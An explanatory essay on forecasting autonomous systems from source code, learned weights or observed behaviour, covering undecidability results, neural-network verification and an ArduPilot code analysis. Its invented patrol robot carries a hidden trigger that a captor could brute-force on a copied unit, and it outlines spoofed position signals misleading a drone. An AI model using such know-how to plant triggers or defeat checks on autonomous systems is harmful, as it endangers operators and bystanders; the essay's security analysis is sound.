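# Predicting an autonomous system from its code and from its observed behaviour, and what changes when an adversary captures it

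## What it means to predict an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions from what it senses, without a person approving each one. Examples include drones, patrol robots, self-driving cars, software agents and even household thermostats. People who build, operate, regulate or fight against such systems want to know in advance what they will do, and there are broadly two ways to find out. One is to examine a system's code or, if it learned its behaviour from data, the numbers set by training. The other is to watch it act. Each method can reveal things that the other misses, and this difference matters most when an adversary has captured a unit or copied its software.

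Definitions of "autonomous" vary. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies the word to anything that performs a task on its own once switched on, including a toaster. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes automation as deterministic and predictable and autonomy as less so, but adds that users cannot always tell the two apart. An earlier UNIDIR summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree and separates it from intelligence. The choice of definition matters little here, because even a system simple enough for a student to program can surprise someone who has never seen inside it.

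### The system and its surroundings

Sensors turn the surroundings into data, such as camera images for a robot or incoming messages and files for a software agent. The policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what the system has sensed and remembered to what it does next. Actuators such as motors, brakes and radios carry out the action. An adversary can interfere at any of these steps. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, trace the steps through a self-driving car, where a camera delivers pixels, a model labels them as a stop sign and the car stops.

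In symbols, the system at each step has an observation *o* and a memory *m*, and the policy π turns the pair into an action *a* and an updated memory *m′*:

(*a*, *m′*) = π(*o*, *m*)

The action then changes the surroundings, or at least the system's place in them, and so helps to determine the next observation. (Some policies involve chance, in which case π gives probabilities for the possible actions.)

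A system with memory can take different actions in response to the same observation on different occasions. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) gives the example of recurrent models, whose output depends on an internal state as well as the input. It also points out that "frozen" systems, which no longer learn, can still be unpredictable, for instance when their training data did not represent the problem well.

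An autonomous system's actions affect what it senses next, which makes forecasting harder still. A robot that turns left sees whatever is on the left, so a forecaster who gets the first turn wrong has the wrong input for predicting the second. Even a forecaster who knows the policy perfectly also needs to know what the system will encounter. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, concludes that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree because their environment triggers them. Limits on the task, area and time of operation reduce the problem.

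The example throughout is an invented patrol robot that circles a fenced depot at night, films what it meets and raises an alarm when it finds a person. Its designers built in an exception so that maintenance crews could approach. When the camera detects one particular sequence of six lights, each in one of ten colours, the robot halts and raises no alarm. Colours may repeat, so there are 10⁶, or one million, possible sequences, only one of which works. That sequence is a trigger, meaning a rare input that causes behaviour the system does not otherwise show. To recognise it, the robot must remember the first five lights when it sees the sixth.

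### Next action, frequency and possibility

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" People who ask this may want any of three different answers.

Someone predicting an autonomous system may want to know its next action in a given situation, such as what a robot will do at this corner with this person in front of it. Even the system's builders may be unable to predict that. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make on each turn, though they could reasonably expect it to play well. In many applications, people use an autonomous system because they cannot specify its actions in advance. Scharre observes that a car has to work out for itself when to stop and turn in a crowded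 city because nobody can list the stops and turns beforehand.

Or they may want to know the frequency of an event over many situations. The answer depends heavily on which situations they count. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. By Scharre's account that was 18 percent of its 11 engagements, a rate that army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 Patriot batteries were deployed and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were millions of opportunities for such a mistake. Both ways of counting are correct, and a commander would need both to be well informed.

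Systems with the same average performance can also differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical systems for driving a car, each with an average performance of 62.5 percent. For one of them, success depends in a simple way on how winding the road is. For another it depends on fog, and for two there may be no usable pattern at all. A passenger setting out into foggy mountains learns very little from the average. This is why the ICRC separates reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. By these definitions, a car that always breaks down in fog is predictable in fog even though it is unreliable there.

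The remaining question is whether the system can ever do a given thing. One observation is enough to show that it can, but showing that it can't requires an argument that covers every case. Doyle and colleagues distinguish testing, which means running the system in several conditions and watching for defects, from verification, which means producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* regards full verification as no longer feasible for many AI systems and proposes forecasting where a system will succeed and where it will fail. That is a sensible goal when failures are accidental, but it helps less against an adversary searching for a single input that makes the system fail.

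The standard guarantee in learning theory, as Papernot and colleagues explain, concerns expected loss, the average error over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. A model could be 100 percent accurate by that measure and still be wrong on a great many inputs that have zero probability under the distribution. An adversary can supply exactly those inputs. Similarly, the forecast that the patrol robot "will raise an alarm when it finds an intruder" could come true every night for ten years, and an intruder with the right six lights could still walk in.

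### Where predictable behaviour ends

According to Scharre, complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely under most operating conditions, and calling them "unpredictable" is a common misunderstanding. But nobody can confidently verify their behaviour under all conditions, and as the systems grow more complex, operators become less sure which conditions will cause failures.

His best example involves eight F-22 fighter jets on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the aircraft were nearly lost. Everybody knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

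Scharre also reports that industry averages ran at 15 to 50 ordinary programming errors per thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing had in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors. These figures are old, and better tools may have reduced error rates since, but the argument holds as long as some errors remain and their locations are unknown.

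The patrol robot is a small-scale example of the same problem. It continues its patrol after 999,999 of the million light sequences. An observer who predicts that it ignores coloured lights will almost always be right, but cannot tell from these successes alone that an exception exists.

### Predicting without understanding

A UNIDIR study by Holland Michel (2020), *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes predictability from understandability. A predictable system does what people expect, and an understandable one acts for reasons they can understand. A system can be either without being the other. A night guard who has watched the robot for a month may be able to predict its route to the minute without knowing anything about its software. Conversely, Deep Blue's engineers knew how their program worked but could not predict its next move.

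The ICRC similarly divides predictability into knowing the process by which a system carries out a task and knowing the outcome. In its view, machine learning makes the process unpredictable, adding to the uncertainty that comes from the system's surroundings. Spazian and colleagues add that a machine's predictability and understandability both depend on who is trying to anticipate its behaviour and in what environment.

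How much a forecaster needs to understand a system depends on the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. That seems right for everyday deployment. But when a rare sequence triggers the behaviour, the record of past behaviour contains no instance to extrapolate from. Unless forecasters stumble on that sequence, they can predict the behaviour only by finding a reason for it, such as a comparison in the code or a structure in the weights.

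### What there is to hold

"The software" of an autonomous system is several separate things, and an adversary may have some of them and lack the rest.

| Item | What it is | In the patrol robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | The program as engineers wrote it, with names and comments | The rule that compares the lights with the right sequence |
| Compiled binary | The same program as machine instructions | The same rule, much harder to read |
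| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network computes | How camera images become "person" or "red light" |
| Mission data | Settings for one deployment | The route, the hours, perhaps the light sequence |
| Cryptographic keys | Secret values that unlock or authenticate data | Access to the radio link with the control room |

Capture means taking physical possession of a unit and the software and data it carries. These usually include the binary, the weights, the mission data and some keys, while the source code stays with the developer. Exfiltration means copying code, weights or data out of their owner's control without taking the machine. A thief who gets into the developer's servers might copy the source code and even the training data, but not the keys to any particular robot.

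### Degrees of access

White-box access means being able to inspect a system's code or weights as well as run it, while black-box access means being able to see only its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale of access for AI auditors. At the black-box end, auditors design inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some inner information, such as the activity of individual neurons or the probabilities behind an output. De facto white-box access lets auditors run any process they like on the system but not copy its parameters. Full white-box access lets them copy the parameters too. The ability to copy adds little for an auditor but is decisive for an adversary, who can experiment on the copy without the owner's permission or knowledge.

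Field observation falls below the lowest point on this scale, because the observer does not choose most of what the system encounters and may not see everything its sensors detect.

Authors disagree about what white-box access includes. Casper and colleagues put source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, but typically not the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include the training data but concede that real access is fragmentary: an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the instructions the system was running under. It is safer to specify which items someone holds than to rely on the label.

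Researchers also disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that such access should be the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, and describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are far too many possible inputs to test, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss. Both can be right about the patrol robot. Each sequence an auditor flashes at it yields real evidence about that sequence, but "guaranteed" is too strong if it covers sequences nobody has tried.

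### Operator and opponent

According to Scharre, an operator has effective control of a system when they can predict what it will do in its environment, including the conditions under which it will fail, and can correct it when it goes wrong. But an opponent can also predict the system's behaviour and exploit it, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". Making the system erratic would be a poor remedy because its operator could no longer rely on it.

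The operator wants a system that is predictable to friends but not to enemies. The six lights are meant to achieve this, because only people who know the sequence, such as a maintenance crew, can count on the robot standing down. But the arrangement depends on a secret, and the robot has to carry some means of recognising that secret on every patrol, where an opponent might seize the machine, as happened to drones in 2026.

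## Predicting behaviour from source code

A program's code, starting state, inputs and random-number seed together determine everything it will do in a run. The seed is the number from which the program's random-number generator computes its "random" numbers, so the same seed gives the same series. Two copies of a program that match in all four will take the same actions in the same order, provided the hardware works and any parallel tasks run in the same sequence.

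Randomness, like memory, can make a system respond differently to the same input. Generative AI randomises its outputs on purpose, as Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) note in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. Whether the cause is randomness or memory, an investigator who has the code and a full log can replay the run exactly.

Code is very good for explaining a run afterwards, and for predicting the next action when the current state and input are known. Longer forecasts are harder because the code doesn't contain the future inputs. Even with those inputs, a forecaster would usually have to run the program for a million steps to learn what it does at step one million. It is harder still to determine whether any input could ever make the program do a certain thing.

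### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

Running a program can confirm that it halts but not that it runs forever, since a program still going after a week might stop the next day. *CWM* (2025), which presents a language model trained on records of running programs, gives the example of a function that runs for 7.5 million years on the input 42 and then finishes. The right answer is that it halts, but any practical test would end long before it did.

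The proof is short. Suppose someone had written a program H that always gives the right answer, so that H(P, x) outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for any program P and input x. They could then write a second program, D, which takes a program P as its input and does the following:

1. Compute H(P, P), which is whether P halts when its input is its own code.
2. If the output is "halts", loop forever.
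3. If the output is "runs forever", stop.

When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H(D, D) is "halts" and stops if H(D, D) is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but some programs are still easy to predict from their code. For example, a program with no loops or recursion always stops.

### Rice's theorem

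Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written. Raising an alarm for every intruder is a semantic property, while containing the word *alarm* is a property of the text that a simple search can check. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

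The patrol robot can illustrate the proof. Suppose someone had a checker that could read any robot's code and determine whether the robot ever stands down. Take any program A and input x. Write a new robot program that first runs A on x, with no outward effect, and stands down as soon as A finishes. This robot stands down if and only if A halts on x. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker. The same construction works for any other non-trivial behaviour in place of standing down. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.)

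Real robots have deadlines and can't calculate endlessly before deciding whether to stop, but even a guarantee that a program will finish doesn't make its behaviour predictable from its source code in every case. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) describe an engineer with a criminal past who installs the software for a railway switch and hands over all the source code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if any sequence of input signals would make the switch send a trolley towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. They prove that no algorithm can always make the right decision, even if she truthfully promises that the software always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input.

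The promise doesn't help. Suppose the switch software reads an input of *n* symbols, simulates some other computation for *n* steps, and misbehaves only if that computation has finished by then. Every run is short, but some input triggers the misbehaviour if and only if the other computation eventually halts. To tell whether the software can ever misbehave, the guard would still have to solve the halting problem.

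This is the closest theoretical match to the patrol robot's lights, but people easily read too much into such results. Englert and colleagues' theorem rules out an algorithm that works on every program a supplier could write. They suggest that this makes it impossible for a defence ministry to re-check all the embedded software in its weapons, but the ministry can still check the particular programs it has bought and refuse to buy any that it cannot check. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) similarly concludes from Rice's theorem that guarantees of "aligned" AI behaviour can never be total. That is true of a tool that has to certify arbitrary programs, but it is still possible to prove some properties of a particular program completely.

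### Real machines are finite

Both theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. Real machines have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them. A deterministic machine with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. Without external input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats the same cycle forever. External inputs complicate this, but an analyst could still in principle list every state, work out where each possible input leads from there, and check whether any path reaches the forbidden action.

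The list of possible states is too long to check in full. Even a cheap microcontroller has thousands of bytes of memory, and just 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

The objection is correct, but it is almost no help to a forecaster who plans to check the states one by one. Any practical method has to handle huge numbers of states at once.

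### Static analysis and proof

Engineers regularly prove useful things about programs, which is the better objection to pessimism about predicting behaviour from code. They get around Rice's theorem by letting their tools output "unknown", by restricting the programs they write, or both.

Static analysis means examining code without running it. One common technique, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with ranges. For example, if a line in a drone's code limits every acceleration command to 5 metres per second squared, the command leaving that line is 5 or less whatever the sensors report. The analysis tool carries this range forward through the following lines. Its ranges include every value that can occur, and usually some that can't. If no value in the range is dangerous, the program is safe in that respect. Otherwise the tool raises a warning, which may be a false alarm.

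Formal proof often relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves, so it remains true after any number of steps. For the patrol robot this might be "the planned position is inside the fence". The analyst proves in general that no single step can make the statement false, which avoids having to check infinitely many steps individually. To prove that a loop ends, an analyst looks for a whole number that falls on each pass and can't go below zero, such as the number of waypoints left to visit. Model checking explores all the states of a program, or of a simplified model small enough to make this feasible.

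Proving how a program will behave is much easier when engineers write it with proof in mind, using bounded loops and fixed amounts of memory. The US defence research agency DARPA did this with parts of a helicopter's software in its HACMS programme. Neural networks need other verification methods. A proof covers only the stated property, so a proof about a robot's planned position does not guarantee its actual position if the position sensor is wrong.

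*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with these techniques on 2,328 C programs from the termination category of a 2025 software verification competition. The task was to decide whether each program stops on all possible inputs. The scoring penalised overconfidence. A correct "terminates" scored 2 points, an "unknown" scored 0, and a wrong "terminates" scored −32.

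The researchers sampled ten answers from each model per program and counted any disagreement as "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind the specialised tool PROTON. Both models date from 2025, so current ones probably do better. Undecidability evidently doesn't prevent good predictions about the programs in such a collection, some of which come from real software.

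But the competition also required a model that predicted a program could run forever to describe the endless path, and a separate tool checked the description. Only 41.4 percent of GPT-5's correct predictions of this kind came with a description that passed. The models also did worse on longer programs. For ordinary debugging, an answer that is nearly always right is useful even without a proof. I would trust it less if the program's author might be hostile, because such an author can choose the sort of program that the model gets wrong.

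### Langton's ant

Even a tiny program can be hard to forecast from its code. Langton's ant, which Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, moves around an infinite grid of black and white squares by two rules:

- On a white square, turn right, paint the square black and move forward one square.
- On a black square, turn left, paint the square white and move forward one square.

If the ant starts on an all-white grid, facing north, its first four moves take it east, south, west and north, back to where it started. That square is now black, so the ant turns left for the first time and moves west. Anyone can work out the later moves the same way on squared paper.

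*How Long Can The Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) reports that the ant's path has a rotational symmetry for about 500 steps and then becomes erratic. Around step 10,000, the ant suddenly starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away along a diagonal forever. Researchers call this the highway.

Neither a diagonal nor the number 104 appears in the two rules. Someone who knows the rules and the grid at step 5,000 can predict step 5,001 with certainty without knowing that the highway will form. Once it has begun, forecasting takes only arithmetic. A million steps is 9,615 full cycles of 104 steps plus 40 more, so the ant will face the same way in a million steps as in 40.

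Mathematicians have proved that the ant eventually leaves any finite region. In simulations it has built a highway from every finite starting pattern tried, but Etse notes that nobody has proved it always will. *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, shows how to arrange coloured squares so that the ant's path computes any chosen logic circuit. Predicting whether the ant will ever visit a given square is therefore at least as hard as working out the result of an arbitrary circuit. With an infinite starting pattern the ant can simulate any computer, and some questions about it become undecidable. For finite patterns, nobody knows whether such questions are decidable, but if the highway always appears, anyone can answer them by running the ant until it does.

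The ant is also an example of how much work a good proof can save. Etse proves that while the ant remains inside a region of *d* squares, the same colouring of the region never occurs twice, so the ant must leave within 2ᵈ steps. For a region two squares high and ten wide, that limit is 1,048,576 steps. A closer, column-by-column analysis lowers the limit to 54, and some starting patterns keep the ant inside for exactly that long.

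### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram popularised the idea, which he called computational irreducibility, that some systems can be predicted only by going through every step. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) formally defines a system as irreducible if, for almost all starting states, any algorithm that predicts the state after *t* steps needs time at least proportional to *t*. The paper's theorem that such systems allow no significant shortcut follows directly from that definition. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular system meets the definition, which is harder to prove.

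Most of the evidence comes from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change colour together according to their neighbours' colours. One automaton, Rule 110, can carry out any computation using eight simple rules. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from this that finding a cell's state many rows down requires simulating each row in turn. That seems too strong, because the ability to carry out any computation makes some long-run questions about Rule 110 undecidable but doesn't prove that every step is necessary. The paper also notes that many problems about cellular automata are P-complete. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this means that using many processors won't speed them up dramatically. This is weaker than the claim that every step must be simulated.

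For Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example, the question was still open when Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to three problems he had wondered about for more than 35 years. According to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, one is whether computing the *n*th cell of the pattern's central column takes effort at least proportional to *n*. Another is whether that column ever starts repeating. Progress has been slow. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that a column can't stay one colour forever if the starting pattern is finite and not blank, but its method doesn't extend to columns that alternate with period two.

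*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) rejects the whole idea as misleading, because a system that is unpredictable in detail may be predictable at a larger scale. Nobody can track every molecule of air in a room, yet a simple law relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature. This is true of many forecasts, such as how often a patrol robot will pass the gate, but it doesn't help with rare exceptions, which disappear in the average.

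Even if the system were irreducible, a forecaster with the code could still simulate it, often much faster than the real machine operates. Usually the bigger problem is not knowing what inputs the system will get.

### Finding the patrol robot's light sequence

Suppose the patrol robot's source code contains a line equivalent to "if the last six lights were red, blue, blue, green, white, amber, then stand down". A reader can search for every place where the program makes the robot stand down, find this line and learn the sequence within minutes. Watching the robot for a month would probably not reveal it. If the engineers keep the sequence in the mission data instead, the source code shows only that the program compares the recent lights with a stored sequence, so the reader also needs the data file.

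The engineers could also store only a hash of the sequence, so that the robot can recognise the sequence without containing a copy of it. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, but a slightly different input gives a completely different one. Computing the hash of a known input is quick, but a good hash function has no known practical method for recovering the input from the string. Each time the robot sees a light, it computes the hash of the last six lights and compares the result with the stored string.

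Someone who reads the hashed version learns that an exception exists, that it takes six lights and that it makes the robot stand down. They may also be able to prove that the robot never stands down unless the two strings match. But they can't read off the sequence. They can't even tell by reading whether any sequence works, because the stored string might be a decoy that none of the million possible sequences produces.

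This is the railway guard's problem on a small scale, except that the difficulty comes from the hash rather than from undecidability. The hash makes the sequence hard to read from the code, but there are only a million possibilities, so someone with a working copy can try them all.

### Reading a real autopilot

ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot that runs on more than a million vehicles. In *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how its version for helicopters and multi-rotor drones controls flight, and asked whether legitimate-looking inputs could make it behave harmfully. They inspected the code by hand, traced how commands pass through it to the motors, and used some simulation.

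They found a chain of nested control loops. The outermost compares the drone's position with its target and sets a desired velocity. Further loops turn this into an acceleration, a tilt, a rate of rotation and finally motor commands. Most of the loops use the same basic formula, in which *e* is the error, meaning the target minus the measurement:

correction = *k*ₚ × *e* + *k*ᵢ × (sum of past errors over time) + *k*_d × (rate of change of *e*)

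A scheduler runs the loops in a fixed order, the slower ones about 50 times a second and the faster ones about 400. A separate part of the program switches between flight modes, such as following a mission or returning to the launch point.

This is enough to predict the direction of many responses. If the drone is too far west, for example, the position loop will command an eastward velocity. The size of the response depends on the three constants *k*. Operators can change these constants, the main loop's frequency and the safety limits without touching the code. Two drones with identical software may therefore fly quite differently, so a forecaster needs the settings as well as the source code.

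The controllers generally treat commands and sensor readings as trustworthy, so false ones can lead correctly written code to take the wrong action. Konapalli and colleagues identify four routes to harmful behaviour: commands, settings, sensor readings and fault-handling rules. Their equations show, for instance, how a small, persistent error in the satellite position signal could shift the drone's estimate of its position without the software rejecting the signal.

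How far a real drone would stray depends on the aircraft, the wind and the other sensors, so it has to be tested. The researchers say they ran their experiments first in simulation and then on hardware, but they report no measurements from either and leave evaluation of the attacks' scope to future work. Their conclusion that such inputs can destabilise flight is plausible, and other researchers' experiments with false commands support part of it, but the evidence this study presents for it is a derivation from code.

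Konapalli and colleagues report that regular scans of the same software with the static analysis tool Coverity found 889 defects over four years, including illegal memory access and variables with no initial value. When the scans ended in 2019, 431 remained unresolved.

ArduPilot's crash detector declares a crash only if several conditions all hold for at least two seconds, including a lean of at least 15 degrees and a horizontal speed below 10 metres per second. Someone who reads the code can therefore predict exactly which measurements will trigger the detector, but not which crashes it might miss. The thresholds appear to come from experience, and Konapalli and colleagues suggest that simulations might find crashes that don't meet all the conditions. Finding them would require a model of how drones fall, which the detector's code doesn't contain.

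## Predicting behaviour from learned weights

The patrol robot has to tell a red light from an amber one before it can compare six lights with the right sequence, and no engineer wrote a rule for that. Engineers collected labelled camera images, and a training algorithm adjusted the weights of a neural network until its labels mostly matched theirs. Anyone who captures the robot can read every weight. But as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains, researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly and still don't know why those operations lead to the behaviour they see. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

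### A network with three neurons

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose the robot's camera reduces the colour of a light to a single number *x* between 0 and 10, with amber close to 3. A network with three neurons could recognise amber like this:

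*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* − 2), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 3), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x* − 4)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The robot treats the light as amber if *y* is more than 0.5.

| *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *y* | Amber? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

A programmer would have written "amber if *x* is between 2.5 and 3.5". The network follows exactly that rule, but neither 2.5 nor 3.5 is among its weights and biases. The rule comes from how the three neurons cancel one another. Without the second neuron, the network would classify every light above 2.5 as amber. Other weights and biases can produce the same behaviour. For example, multiplying the first neuron's weight and bias by 10 and dividing its contribution to *y* by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

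With so few neurons it is still possible to recover the rule by hand. Each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero), which allows 2³ = 8 patterns, though only four of them can occur here because the neurons switch on in order as *x* rises. Within each pattern the network is just a straight line. When *x* is more than 4, all three neurons are on, and

*y* = (*x* − 2) − 2(*x* − 3) + (*x* − 4) = 0

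So no light above 4 can count as amber. This prediction covers infinitely many inputs, most of which nobody has tried. But each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns that might need checking.

### What a verification tool proves

Formal verification of neural networks automates this kind of argument. The user supplies a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool looks for a permitted input that violates the condition, and either finds one, proves none exists, or stops without an answer.

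Many queries concern robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every input *x′* that differs from *x* by at most δ in each coordinate. For an image, this means that changing each pixel value by at most δ cannot change the label. The three-neuron network is robust at *x* = 3 for δ = 0.4 but not for δ = 0.6, because it rejects a light at 3.6.

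The fastest tools pass ranges of values through the network, much as static analysis does with ordinary code. The resulting ranges can be far too wide. If *x* lies between 5 and 6, then *h*₁ lies between 3 and 4, *h*₂ between 2 and 3, and *h*₃ between 1 and 2. Combining these ranges as if they were independent puts *y* between −2 and 2, so the tool can't rule out "amber", even though *y* is 0 for every *x* in that range. The best tools use tighter bounds, and if a bound is still inconclusive, they split a neuron into its on and off cases and analyse each case separately.

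Katz and colleagues applied their method to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Together the networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't prove that the system never gives faulty advice in encounters that weren't simulated.

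Three hundred neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but the tool could discard most of them in large groups. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which one network's advice broke the intended rule, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulation. The proofs were often slow. One property took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. Running time also depends on how much the query covers. At one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

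### Why verification is hard

A ReLU network has finitely many on/off patterns, so a computer can always answer a query about it eventually, which is not true of the general questions about programs that Rice's theorem covers. Katz and colleagues proved that answering such queries is nonetheless NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here by running the network on a proposed counterexample. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so if P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem.

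The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU neuron can evaluate that clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all *m* clauses, and the query is whether the total can reach *m*.

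Network inputs can also be fractions, so the query has to exclude them. One way is to compute *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input between 0 and 1 and require the result to be 0, which happens only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. (The corresponding step in the 2017 paper also accepts a value of one half. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and the theorem still holds.) A tool that could answer every such query quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

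*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the bend in the activation function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that if neurons pass on their totals unchanged, verification becomes a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Engineers often round weights to a few bits to fit a network on a small machine, and *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verifying such networks against conditions on individual bits is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe to be harder still.

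In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes time exponential in *n*. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof and simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. The refutation doesn't affect Katz and colleagues' result, which doesn't use the hypothesis. P versus NP is still open, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be much slower than any polynomial.

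Some finer results did depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A simple way to verify a network with *d* inputs and ℓ layers, each with up to *n* neurons, is to check each of its linear pieces, of which there can be about *n*^((ℓ−1)*d*). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that this method is essentially optimal if the hypothesis is true. Since the hypothesis has been refuted, much faster exact methods may exist. Their proofs of NP-hardness and W-hardness are still valid. W-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem stays difficult even when one quantity, here the number of inputs, is small. The strength of that evidence depends on a separate conjecture, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied and which remains open after the refutation.

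The new 3-SAT algorithm does not immediately make verification tools faster. To use it, someone would have to translate the network into a formula, and the formula could be so much larger than the network that the gain in speed disappears.

### What current tools can handle

Worst-case results are often a poor guide to the cases people care about, so it helps to look at actual performance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 percent. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including the five on which the 2017 method had timed out, with a limit of about two minutes per query. Four tools solved all 100 queries that encoded random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

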